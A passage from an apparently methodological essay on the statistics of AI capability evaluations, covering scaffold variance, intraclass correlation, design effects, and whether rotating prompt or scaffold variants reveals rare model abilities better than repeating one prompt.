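Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied scaffold effects on a larger scale in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysing 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. The runs cover nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models (the same model at two reasoning settings counts as two).

Their method, generalizability theory, comes from testing people. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, but also on the question and the examiner. Some examiners are strict with everyone, which doesn't affect who comes top. Others favour a particular style of writing, and this does change the order. Generalizability theory splits the variation in marks among these sources, then calculates how reliable the ranking would be with more questions or more examiners. For Hardy and colleagues, models take the place of the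 pupils, tasks the questions and scaffolds the examiners. The reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

R = V(M) / [V(M) + V(MT)/t + V(MS)/s + V(E)/(t × s)],

where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. Each V is a variance:

- V(M) comes from lasting differences between models;
- V(MT) comes from particular models suiting particular tasks;
- V(MS) comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds;
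- V(E) is everything left over, including chance.

R lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the ranking would stay the same with new tasks and new scaffolds of the same kind.

Adding tasks shrinks V(MT)/t and V(E)/(t × s) but not V(MS)/s, which doesn't depend on t. As the number of tasks grows, R approaches an upper limit of V(M) / [V(M) + V(MS)/s].

Suppose V(M), V(MT) and V(MS) are all 1 and V(E) is 3.29, the value fixed in Hardy and colleagues' statistical model. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, R is 0.64. With infinitely many tasks and still two scaffolds, R rises only to 0.67. With 25 tasks and four scaffolds, which takes the same number of runs as the original design, R is 0.76.

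Results on the real benchmarks were similar. Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.841 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097, on the airline section of τ-bench, and by only 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold were more reliable, between 0.935 and 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore rank the systems it tested precisely and still be a poor guide to how the underlying models compare.

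Hardy and colleagues also calculate an *inter-scaffold reliability*, which measures how similar the model rankings from two randomly chosen scaffolds would be on the same tasks. It ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

Repeating one scaffold has the same limitation in a capability test. More attempts reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but they don't reduce the error from a mismatch between the model and the scaffold. A claim that a model can't do something is also harder to support than a ranking. A scaffold that holds back every model equally doesn't change their order, so its effect drops out of the formula above, but it can lower a dangerous model's score below a safety threshold. When Hardy and colleagues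 calculated the reliability of the scores themselves rather than the ranking, it was lower on every benchmark and close to zero on several.

### Different scaffolds solve different tasks

The most important result for rotation comes from a statistical model fitted to all nine benchmarks together. It separates a scaffold's overall effect, which raises or lowers success on every task, from its effect on particular tasks. For example, two scaffolds could each solve five of ten tasks, giving them the same score, but solve eight between them because only two of those tasks overlap.

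Hardy and colleagues found that scaffolds strongly affect success rates on particular tasks. The effects had a standard deviation of 1.03 across pairs of task and scaffold, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). For a task with a 20% success rate under a typical scaffold, a scaffold that suits it one standard deviation better raises the rate to about 41%, and one that suits it one standard deviation worse lowers it to about 8%. These effects go in opposite directions on different tasks, so they largely cancel in a benchmark's average.

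Chance in single runs matters less here than it did for the Brittlebench scores, which came from one run per question and version. The estimate for each pair of task and scaffold uses about a dozen runs on average, mostly by different models, so one lucky run would have little influence on it.

The comparison with models is less certain. The analysis gives an 84% probability that the match between scaffold and task varies more than the match between model and task. If so, changing the scaffold has more effect on which tasks are solved than changing the model does. Some scaffolds may well also be better overall, since the study's estimate for overall scaffold effects is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74.

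As with wordings, a scaffold that looks no better than the current one across a benchmark may still work on a single dangerous task where the current one fails. Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time under a typical scaffold. A scaffold that suits the task two standard deviations better would raise the rate to about 14%, but only about one scaffold in forty would suit it that well. Trying two or three scaffolds is therefore a real improvement on trying one, but it still leaves a good chance of missing the best.

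### Is a different scaffold still the same test?

Unlike a paraphrase, a better scaffold may give the model something new, such as a tool, a longer memory or a second chance. So one could object that a success with the better scaffold shows only that a stronger system can do more, not that the earlier test was badly run. The objection applies to much of the evidence above. For each benchmark, Hardy and colleagues usually compare a general-purpose scaffold with others built specially for that benchmark.

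In an extreme case reported by Zhang and colleagues, the original scaffold for their data-collection benchmark retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result without using the model. On one task, seven models from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Fable 5 submitted identical, fully correct data. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four were always right, GPT-4o was right in two runs out of five, and the other two scored zero. Under the original scoring, a script with no language model scored 96.8 on the whole benchmark, compared with 97.5 for the leading models. Success with such a scaffold is not evidence that the model has the ability being tested. Running the scaffold without a model, or with a very weak one, is an easy way to check whether the scaffold is responsible for the success.

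Scaffold changes can be divided into *equal-power variants* and *upgrades*. An equal-power variant gives the model the same information, tools, budget and decisions to make, but arranges them differently. An upgrade gives the model more information, tools or budget, or takes over part of its work.

| Part of the scaffold | Equal-power variant | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembly | Puts the task before the rules instead of after them | Adds a hint or a worked solution |
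| Tool list | Renames or redescribes the same tools | Adds a debugger or a web browser |
| Context management | Shortens old messages by a different rule, within the same limit | Adds a searchable store of everything the model has read |
| Error handling | Reports the same error in different words | Corrects and resends failed requests automatically |
| Stopping rule | Asks for the final answer in a different way | Allows ten times as many steps |

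Scaffolds with the same tools don't always give a model the same resources. Starace's two planning scaffolds share the same tools, but only one has a rater that can send an answer back, which amounts to an extra try. Equal resources also don't guarantee equal results for a particular model, as the opposite results for Haiku and Gemini show. The important conditions are that the versions have the same resources and that neither is clearly better across a broad set of tasks.

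An inability argument needs tests of both stronger scaffolds and equal-power variants. A ranking of models can fairly use one standard scaffold, even if some models would do better with another, but an inability argument has to hold for the best scaffold a misuser could realistically obtain, just as it does for the best prompt. An evaluator who tests only equal-power variants of a poor scaffold will miss that stronger scaffold. The difference can be large. Starace cites a result from Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 33% to 62.2% on a programming benchmark when the researchers put more effort into elicitation. Once the evaluator has a strong scaffold, testing equal-power variants of it can show whether the remaining failures come from quirks in its design.

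Evaluators shouldn't pool failures from weak scaffolds with those from strong ones. Suppose an evaluator makes 80 attempts with a scaffold that could never have worked and 20 with a strong one, and all of them fail. Counting all 100 attempts equally gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.95% on the success rate. Only the 20 attempts with the strong scaffold are evidence of what it can achieve, and they give an upper bound of 13.9%.

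## When does varying the prompt tell more than repeating it?

The measurements suggest that success rates often differ between equivalent wordings or scaffolds, at least on individual tasks. When they do, a two-level statistical model shows how informative repeated attempts are.

### A model with two levels

At the upper level of the statistical model, a prompt variant v is drawn at random from all the wordings that competent evaluators might write for one task. Each variant has its own success rate, p_v. At the lower level, the evaluator makes attempts with that variant, and each one succeeds independently with probability p_v. The same model applies to scaffolds.

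Let μ be the average of p_v over the population. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single outcome is μ(1 − μ), and it splits into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = Var(p_v) + average of p_v(1 − p_v).

The first part comes from differences between variants, and the second is the randomness that remains once the variant is fixed. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share that comes from differences between variants:

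ρ = Var(p_v) / [μ(1 − μ)].

It is 0 when all variants have the same success rate, and 1 when each variant either always succeeds or always fails.

Suppose 5% of wordings succeed 20% of the time and the rest never succeed. Then μ is 1%. The average of p_v² is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, so the variance between wordings is 0.002 − 0.01² = 0.0019. Dividing by 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 gives a ρ of about 0.19.

ρ is also the correlation between two attempts with the same variant. If s is the chance that a second attempt succeeds when the first one did, then

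ρ = (s − μ) / (1 − μ).

In the example, one success proves that the wording is among the 5% that work, so s is 20% and the formula again gives 0.19. The formula also shows that ρ can't be larger than the success rate of the best variant. For example, if the best wording for a task works only 3% of the time, ρ is at most 0.03.

Researchers also use "intraclass correlation" for other groupings. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) groups attempts by task, so its intraclass correlation is the share of variance due to differences in task difficulty. A high value there means that single attempts reliably show which tasks an agent can do, whereas in the two-level model it means that repeating one variant adds little.

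### What a hundred runs of one wording are worth

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they assign whole general practices, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. Patients at the same practice tend to resemble each other, so these trials need more patients. The number needed is multiplied by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per practice and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for patients at the same practice.

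Even a small ρ can produce a large design effect. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* (Martin, Girling and colleagues, 2016) analysed 430 British practices and found a ρ of 0.032 for a standard measure of blood sugar in people with diabetes. The median practice had 241 such patients, which makes the design effect 8.7. Those 241 patients give about as precise an estimate of the national average as 28 chosen at random from the whole country.

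In a capability test, the variants play the part of the practices. An evaluator who makes m attempts with one randomly chosen variant and averages the results gets an estimate of μ with variance

Var(p_v) + [average of p_v(1 − p_v)]/m = [μ(1 − μ)/m] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor on the right is the variance that m fully independent attempts would give, and the second is the design effect. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent attempts that would give an equally precise estimate. For k variants with m attempts each, it is

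km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

In the example, a hundred attempts at one wording have a design effect of 20, so the effective sample size is 5. Further attempts barely help, because the effective sample size of a single variant can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 5.2 here.

The hundred attempts are independent trials of that one wording, but they provide only about as much information about the population of wordings as five attempts would if each used a separately sampled wording.

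Collecting more data with a single set-up can therefore make a conclusion about the population less trustworthy. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two model answers is better. Messing replaced the voters with language model judges and simulated an analyst who uses one judge and one prompt. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true average over all the judges and prompts in the experiment 95% of the time. The analyst's interval did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the true average only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for that particular judge and prompt. When Messing averaged over three judges and five prompts and included their variation in the interval, it contained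 the true average at least 95% of the time.

### An old mistake in psychology

Psychologists have known about this problem for half a century. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Herbert Clark (1973) criticised how they analysed experiments on language. An experimenter might test whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs by showing a few dozen words to many participants. The usual analysis treated the participants, but not the words, as a sample from a larger population.

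*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises Clark's argument that words, like people, have quirks. All the responses to one word share that word's quirks, so they are not independent evidence. Barr and colleagues compare this to a test of two cat foods that measures 56 meals but uses only seven cats, so the sample is less adequate than it first seems.

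On his research page, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, Clark describes the resulting claims as often "wildly exaggerated". Forster and Dickinson used simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) to confirm that the error could be large. In extreme cases, standard tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have.

An evaluator who repeats one prompt and draws a conclusion about the model makes the mistake Clark described, with a sample of one item. In psychology this mistake produced false positives, but in a capability test it can cause the evaluator to miss an ability the model has.

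Clark proposed a stricter significance test that treats both participants and words as samples. Forster and Dickinson, among others, found it too cautious when the words hardly differed. Psychologists have since moved to mixed-effects models, which estimate from the data how much participants and words vary. These models can't help with a capability test that uses a single prompt, because one prompt gives no information about the differences between prompts.

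### The chance of seeing a success

An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability usually cares less about a precise average than about whether any attempt succeeds. If the evaluator picks k variants at random and makes m attempts with each, the chance that every attempt fails is

[average of (1 − p_v)^m]^k.

The table applies this to a hundred attempts in the running example, where 5% of wordings succeed 20% of the time.

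| Design | Effective sample size | Chance of including a wording that works | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 attempts | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 wordings, 10 attempts each | 37 | 40% | 37% |
| 20 wordings, 5 attempts each | 57 | 64% | 50% |
| 100 wordings, 1 attempt each | 100 | 99% | 63% |

All four designs average one success per evaluator, but they distribute the successes differently. With a single wording, 95 out of 100 evaluators see no successes, and the other five see about 20 each. Rotation spreads the successes over many more evaluators.

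The third column shows why the single wording does so badly. If that wording works, a hundred attempts will almost certainly show it, but the evaluator has only a 5% chance of picking one that works. A hundred wordings almost certainly include several that work, but each gets only one attempt and will probably fail it. In this example, the risk of picking a wording that doesn't work is a much worse problem than having only one attempt per wording.

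If every wording succeeded 1% of the time, μ would still be 1%, but all four designs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, so rotation would make no difference.

A hundred failures are also stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability when each attempt uses a different wording. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that no wording works for this model and a 50% chance that the wordings behave as in the example. A hundred failures with one wording lower the probability that the model has the ability only to 49%, while one failure with each of a hundred wordings lowers it to 27%.

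### Why rotation can't lose when variants are chosen at random

The table's ordering holds for any spread of success rates. The proof uses Jensen's inequality: if a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average input.

Let q = 1 − p_v be the chance that an attempt with variant v fails, and write E for the average over variants. Compare two ways of dividing n attempts, with m attempts per variant or with a larger number M. Because M/m is greater than 1, raising a number to the power M/m is a curve that bends upwards. Applying Jensen's inequality to q^m gives

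E[q^M] = E[(q^m)^(M/m)] ≥ (E[q^m])^(M/m).

Raising both sides to the power n/M gives

(E[q^M])^(n/M) ≥ (E[q^m])^(n/m).

The left side is the chance that all n attempts fail with M attempts per variant, and the right side is the same chance with m. Spreading the n attempts over more variants therefore never raises the chance that they all fail. One attempt per variant gives the lowest chance, (1 − μ)^n. The two sides are equal only when every variant has the same success rate.

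The proof shows which design is better but not by how much. Suppose half of the wordings succeed 0.5% of the time and the other half 1.5%. The average is again 1%, but a hundred attempts with a single wording have a 59% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% for one attempt with each of a hundred wordings. Few evaluators would write 99 extra prompts for that small a gain. In the running example, switching from one wording to a hundred raises the chance from 5% to 63%.

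Effective sample size is only a rough guide to these chances. With 20 wordings and five attempts each, the effective sample size is 57. That many independent attempts with a 1% success rate would produce at least one success 43% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. The figures differ because effective sample size takes into account only the mean and variance of the success rates, while the chance that every attempt fails depends on their whole distribution.

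### When repeating one prompt is better

The proof assumes that the evaluator picks variants at random, which isn't true of an evaluator who has spent a week improving a prompt. If the tuned prompt succeeds 3% of the time, a hundred attempts with it will produce at least one success 95% of the time, compared with 63% for rotating through a hundred ordinary wordings.

In general, repeating a prompt beats making one attempt with each of many variants whenever that prompt's success rate is above the variants' average. But the evaluator doesn't know that rate, and a prompt tuned on similar tasks may contain something that makes it fail on this one. Suppose it succeeds either 3% of the time or never. The evaluator would have to be about two-thirds sure of the 3% rate for repetition to match rotation. Each design would then have about a 63% chance of at least one success, while splitting the attempts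 equally between the tuned prompt and rotation would give 71%. The evaluator could also rotate through variants of the tuned prompt. The proof then applies within this narrower population, which may have a much higher average success rate.

There is some evidence that deliberate changes to a prompt can affect a model's answers more than random rewording. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model. Paraphrasing the plain request, reordering its information or adding spelling errors left originality about the same. Originality rose when the prompt described the model as the most creative person on the planet, suggested different fields to think about, or warned against obvious ideas. An evaluator who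 tried only paraphrases of the plain request, even a hundred of them, would probably have missed these gains.

Two well-known techniques, giving an example and asking the model to think step by step, brought no significant improvement. The best prompt also depended on the model. The "most creative person" prompt made a big difference to Grok 4.1, which ranked first among the 12 models with it but as low as 11th with other prompts. The same prompt did little for Llama 3.3 70B. A prompt tuned on one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

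Rotating prompts can also do worse than repeating one if some of the variants are faulty. Suppose all sound wordings succeed 1% of the time, but a third of the evaluator's variants contain a mistake that makes success impossible. One attempt with each of a hundred variants then has a 49% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 63% for a hundred attempts with one sound wording. Messing found a faulty variant when testing prompts for MMLU. Four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded it because it changed the required answer format.

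Rotation also protects only against problems in the part of the set-up that varies. Rewording the task can't help if the scaffold cuts off every run too early. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found a milder case. They tried several prompts that told a coding agent to check its own answer, the strongest of which told it not to submit until the check was convincing. The prompts hardly changed how the agent checked its work, but a dedicated checking tool made a substantial difference. An evaluator who suspects that a model fails because it doesn't check its work would learn little from varying that instruction.

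### How large is ρ in practice?

The benefit of rotation depends on ρ, which most studies of prompt sensitivity can't estimate because they run each version only once. Haase and colleagues ran each version repeatedly, measuring the average originality of the ideas in each response and the number of ideas it contained. The first four rows of the table show how much of the variance in each measure came from each source.

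| | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between models | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Differences between prompts | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular prompts suiting particular models | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats of the same prompt on the same model | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| ρ for one model | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Effective sample size of 100 runs of one prompt | 1.2 | 3.2 |

An evaluator tests one model at a time, so differences between models don't affect ρ. The variation between prompts is the sum of the second and third rows, and ρ is that sum divided by the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. For originality, ρ is 48.5/59.1, or 0.82. For a typical model in the study, a hundred runs of one prompt therefore estimate average originality across prompts only slightly better than a single run does.

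This figure is much too high for most capability tests. The originality score is the mean over about 48 ideas per response, so much of the randomness within a response cancels out, but a capability test usually records only one success or failure. Some of the prompts also asked for unusual ideas, which the scoring rewarded, so they were not equivalent variants. The study doesn't give a separate ρ for the minor rewordings, but it would probably be far lower, because their originality scores were similar. And on a task that a model nearly always fails, a ρ of 0.82 would require some wording to succeed at least 82% of the time.

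The experiment does resemble a capability test in its rare results. Grok 4.1 ranked third on average but produced 66 of the top 1% of responses by originality, more than half of them. Its most original work came with the "most creative person" prompt, so many of those 66 responses probably did too. An evaluator who repeated a different prompt a hundred times might have seen few responses that original.

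Messing's results seem to point the other way. When language models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe in an annotation task, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judges accounted for 43.8%. On MMLU, all the terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7%. Including the faulty fifth variant and marking its cut-off answers wrong would have raised that to 70%.

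These percentages describe the uncertainty in an average over all the items in a test, where gains on some items largely cancel losses on others, so they are not estimates of ρ. Messing's formula divides the variance from particular prompts suiting particular items by the number of items. If an evaluator has only one dangerous task, that variance counts in full. ρ can therefore be large on single items even when the prompt share for the whole benchmark is 2.7%.

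Annotation is also an easy task to prompt for. The judges only had to read a text and choose a label, and 94% of the responses were safe. A misleading instruction could reduce performance more on tasks that require finding a method or carrying out a long series of actions.

Messing's analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, is closer to a capability test. It treats scaffolds as prompt variants and covers 22,198 attempts by 17 models with six scaffolds. The benchmark's published confidence intervals reflect only reruns of the same tasks and separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing included the variation between tasks and the way particular scaffolds suited particular models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. But these results again average over many tasks, so they don't give ρ for any single task.

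Kunievsky and Evans (*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, 2026) come closer to measuring ρ for equivalent wordings. They made ten paraphrases of each question by translating it through several languages and back into English, then collected 25 responses to each from five open models. The questions asked for numerical estimates on everyday topics such as travel and personal finance. Compared with the two smallest models, the larger ones gave answers that varied more between wordings and less between repeats of the same prompt. Both differences raise ρ. If this pattern also holds for success rates, repeating one prompt is less informative for larger models. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and Kunievsky and Evans leave reasoning models and tool use to future work.

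Of the tasks in these studies, those of Wiedmann and colleagues look most like the tasks in a capability test. Their coding agents had to find and run published scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. The researchers tried 432 configurations on each of four tasks. About 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration, and 46% came from differences between configurations. The 46% isn't an estimate of ρ for equivalent variants, because the configurations differed in model size and in how much information and time the agent had, and because the calculation leaves out runs that did no better than a trivial answer. The result does show that a single run per configuration can be very misleading, even when the configurations differ a great deal.

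In the scaffold study by Hardy and colleagues, the effects of scaffolds on particular tasks have a standard deviation of 1.03 in log-odds, which allows a rough estimate of ρ for a hard task. If a task has a 2% success rate with a typical scaffold and the effects follow a bell curve, the average success rate over scaffolds is 3.2%, because a few scaffolds do much better than the typical one, and ρ is about 0.04. Dividing the variances in log-odds instead gives 0.24, but Martin and colleagues warn against using that figure in a design effect, because it applies to an unobserved scale rather than to the successes and failures themselves.

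With a ρ of 0.04, a hundred attempts with one randomly chosen scaffold are worth about 19 independent ones. They would produce at least one success 78% of the time. Ten scaffolds with ten attempts each would raise this to 94%, and a hundred scaffolds with one attempt each would raise it only to 96%. So under these assumptions, a handful of scaffolds could provide most of the benefit of rotation. Many of the scaffolds in that study were not equally powerful, so the benefit from equivalent ones may well be smaller.

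An evaluator can also estimate ρ directly with a small pilot. The design effect is the observed variance of the average divided by the variance the same number of independent attempts would give. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* estimates ρ by subtracting 1 from the design effect and dividing the result by one less than the number of observations per cluster. For example, if five attempts per wording give a design effect of 2, ρ is 1/4.

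This method can't estimate ρ when every attempt fails. The observed variance is then zero both between and within variants, and the data are equally consistent with any value of ρ. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from other data, such as results on an easier version of the task that the model sometimes completes. But variants that differ greatly on the easier version may not differ in the same way on the harder one.

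## What happened when varied and repeated prompts were compared directly?

The two-level model predicts that rotation helps when success rates differ between equivalent variants. Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025), of the security firm Pattern Labs, tested both parts of this prediction most directly in *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*. They ran each variant many times to check whether success rates really differed, then compared rotation with repetition on a set of programming problems. They tested two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini.

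### Fifty attempts with each variant

Dalal and colleagues went beyond paraphrasing and had experts check that the variants were still equivalent. For the programming tasks, the model being tested rewrote each problem with a new backstory, notation and variable names, but kept the input and output formats so that the original tests could grade the answers.

For the capture-the-flag tasks, the model rewrote the source code of the server it would later attack, giving the server a new purpose and software design. An automated check discarded any version on which the original attack script, written by an expert, no longer worked. The model reads this source code when it looks for the flaw, so the variants change what it has to analyse as well as the task description.

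The server in Claude's task had a flaw in how it unpacked untrusted data, which let an attacker run code on it. In o3-mini's task, a four-digit password protected the flag. A short delay after each wrong guess made it too slow to try the codes one at a time, so the model had to send many guesses in parallel. Each attempt allowed 20 interactions of up to two minutes each.

For each model, the researchers chose one programming task and one capture-the-flag task that the model solved some of the time. They made 25 variants of each programming task and 30 of each capture-the-flag task. Experts rejected three of the 50 programming variants and none of the capture-the-flag variants. The model then made 50 attempts with each variant.

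Even if all variants of a task had the same true success rate, their observed rates would differ by chance. With a true rate of 60%, the observed rate over 50 attempts has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Dalal and colleagues simulated this chance variation. For all four tasks, fewer than 1 in 2,000 simulations produced differences as large as the real ones.

Success rates can differ widely between variants of the same problem. In one pair, both variants ask for the largest number of colours that can be used on a row of segments under the same rule, but one is about a craftsman's stone pathway and the other about a spaceship corridor. o3-mini solved the pathway version 28% of the time (95% confidence interval 22–34%) and the spaceship version 80% of the time (74–85%). It solved the original 63% of the time.

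Such large gaps seem to be unusual. The p-values allow a rough estimate of ρ, assuming that the simulation compared the variance of the success rates with the variance expected by chance, as such tests usually do. For Claude's capture-the-flag task, a p-value of 0.00005 with 30 variants corresponds to a variance about 2.4 times that expected by chance. This ratio is the design effect, so ρ is about (2.4 − 1)/49, or 0.03. The other three tasks give values of ρ between 0.03 and 0.04. At these values, a hundred attempts with one randomly chosen variant would estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 20 to 27 attempts that each used a different variant. On a task with a 60% average, a ρ of 0.03 means that variants typically differ from the average by 8 or 9 percentage points.

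To gauge the size of these differences, the researchers also gave Claude hints on 25 variants of its programming task. The average success rate was 60% without a hint, 68% with the hint "Use dynamic programming", and 87% with a detailed description of a solution. Claude did better on some variants without a hint than on others with one, which Dalal and colleagues take as a sign of how much equivalent variants matter. The argument is weak for the short hint, which raised the average by only 8 points. If each variant's rate again came from 50 attempts, chance would produce a lot of overlap between the two groups even if wording had no effect.

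### Rotation against repetition on 60 problems

For the main comparison, Dalal and colleagues took 60 competition-level problems from APPS, a public programming benchmark, and generated 150 solutions to each. They also had the model write 25 variants of each problem, which nobody checked, and generated six solutions to each variant. They then substituted the observed share of successes for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. For rotation, this gives the chance of at least one success when each of k attempts uses a different random variant.

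Because APPS is public, the models may have memorised some of the original problems, which would favour repetition. The researchers therefore made a second, "private" set by replacing each original with one of its variants. The table shows the average pass@k in percent.

| Set and model | Design | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Repetition | 29.8 | 40.4 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
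| | Rotation | 26.5 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| Public, o3-mini | Repetition | 57.1 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 75.7 |
| | Rotation | 55.3 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| Private, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Repetition | 26.2 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 42.7 |
| | Rotation | 26.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| Private, o3-mini | Repetition | 56.4 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| | Rotation | 55.3 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

On the public set, a single attempt succeeded more often with the original prompt than with a variant, by 3.3 percentage points for Claude and 1.8 for o3-mini. Memorisation or the occasional faulty variant could explain this. Rotating prompts still overtook repeating the same one, by the fifth attempt for o3-mini and the tenth for Claude.

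The lead at 20 attempts is only 0.5 points for Claude and 0.9 for o3-mini, though, which is between a third and a half of one problem out of 60. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and chance could easily produce such a gap. If a problem has a true success rate of 2%, the estimate of its pass@20 from 150 attempts has a standard deviation of about 15 points. Two or three such problems could create or erase a half-point lead. The public results are best read as a tie, even though rotation was probably at a disadvantage.

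### Why the private gain is larger

On the private set, rotation scores 5.4 points higher than repetition for Claude and 2.0 points higher for o3-mini. Claude's gap is wider than on the public set almost entirely because its pass@20 with repetition is 4.7 points lower on the private set, while its pass@20 with rotation is 0.2 points higher.

Part of that fall is probably real. Claude's single-attempt success rate dropped from 29.8% to 26.2%, very close to the variants' average, as one would expect after replacing a memorised problem with a disguised one.

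But the researchers' method of estimating the private scores also favours rotation. They generated 20 solutions to each variant, made the variant with the median success rate the new original, and estimated its rate from 20 solutions. The estimate for rotation used at least 144 solutions from the other 24 variants. Calculating pass@k from an observed success rate understates it, and this bias is larger for repetition because its sample is smaller.

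If a model solves a problem 2% of the time in every wording, the true pass@20 is 33% with either design. A set of twenty solutions contains no successes about 67% of the time, giving an estimate of 0. It contains one success 27% of the time, giving an estimate of 64%, and two successes 5% of the time, giving 88%. The average estimate is about 23%. With 144 solutions, the same formula averages between 31% and 32%. Rotation would therefore appear to be about 8 points better even though it makes no difference on this problem.

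The bias is larger at a true rate of 5%, where 20 solutions give an average estimate of 48% for a true pass@20 of 64%. It disappears for problems that the model always or never solves. As a rough estimate, if Claude always solved 12 of the 60 problems, solved 12 at a 30% rate and 8 at a 5% rate, and never solved the other 28, the bias would lower the average repetition score at 20 attempts by a little over 2 points, less than half of the 5.4-point lead. This assumed mix comes within a point of Claude's private-set score with rotation at every number of attempts in the table. The bias would grow with the number of problems that have low success rates.

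This calculation assumes that the researchers generated 20 new solutions to the chosen variant. If they reused the 20 that had identified it as the median, the bias would differ. On the 2% problem, the median variant would nearly always have no successes, so repetition would score zero. On the 5% problem, it would usually have one success, so the estimate would be about right.

Dalal and colleagues plot the variants' average success rate against the original's and find that, on the private set, variants tend to do better than the original on hard problems and worse on easy ones. They see this as support for their theory. However, a noisy estimate of the original's success rate would create the same pattern. If an original does badly by chance in its 20 attempts, it looks hard and its variants appear to do better.

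A fairer comparison would give both designs the same number of attempts, use Chen and colleagues' unbiased estimator, report margins of error, and include agent tasks. Dalal and colleagues tested whether variants differed on the capture-the-flag tasks, but compared rotation with repetition only on APPS, where the model writes a complete program in a single answer.

### A theorem that makes impossible tasks solvable

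Dalal and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They model each variant's success rate as the original prompt's success rate, p, plus a random amount drawn uniformly from −w to w. If the result is below 0, they set it to 0, and if it is above 1, they set it to 1.

For a task with p = 0, half the variants get a negative number, which becomes 0. The other half have success rates spread evenly between 0 and w, with an average of w/2. The average over all variants is therefore w/4. Higher values of p only raise it, so for every task

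pass@k with rotation ≥ 1 − (1 − w/4)^k.

With w = 0.2, this is at least 40% for 10 attempts and 99.4% for 100, even if the original prompt never works.

The theorem can't help an evaluator decide whether a hundred failures mean a task is beyond the model, because it assumes that half the variants of even an impossible task are solvable. It also conflicts with the APPS results. With w = 0.2, rotation should achieve a pass@20 of at least 64% on every problem, but Claude's average was 48%.

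The theorem's second guarantee, that rotation never falls behind repetition by more than (w/4)^k, is not quite true. With w = 0.2, p = 0.95 and two attempts, repetition fails 0.25% of the time and rotation fails 0.61% of the time. The difference of 0.36 percentage points exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.25. The error doesn't matter in practice, since both designs nearly always succeed on such an easy task.

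How differences between variants carry over to hard tasks matters much more. The theorem assumes they stay the same in percentage points, however low the success rate. Hardy and colleagues instead measured scaffold effects in log-odds, where a fixed difference amounts to fewer percentage points as the success rate approaches zero. On that scale, a ρ of 0.03 at a success rate of 60% corresponds to a standard deviation between variants of about 0.35. If that also holds for a task with an average success rate of 1%, a variant one standard deviation better than average would succeed only about 1.4% of the time. A hundred attempts with one random variant would then have about a 61% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% for rotation.

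Outliers could still make rotation worthwhile. The success rates of o3-mini with the pathway and spaceship versions differ by 2.3 in log-odds, which on a hard task would be the difference between succeeding 1% and 9% of the time. Experiments on tasks that models solve half the time can't show how common such outliers are on tasks they almost never solve.

### New wording or a new approach

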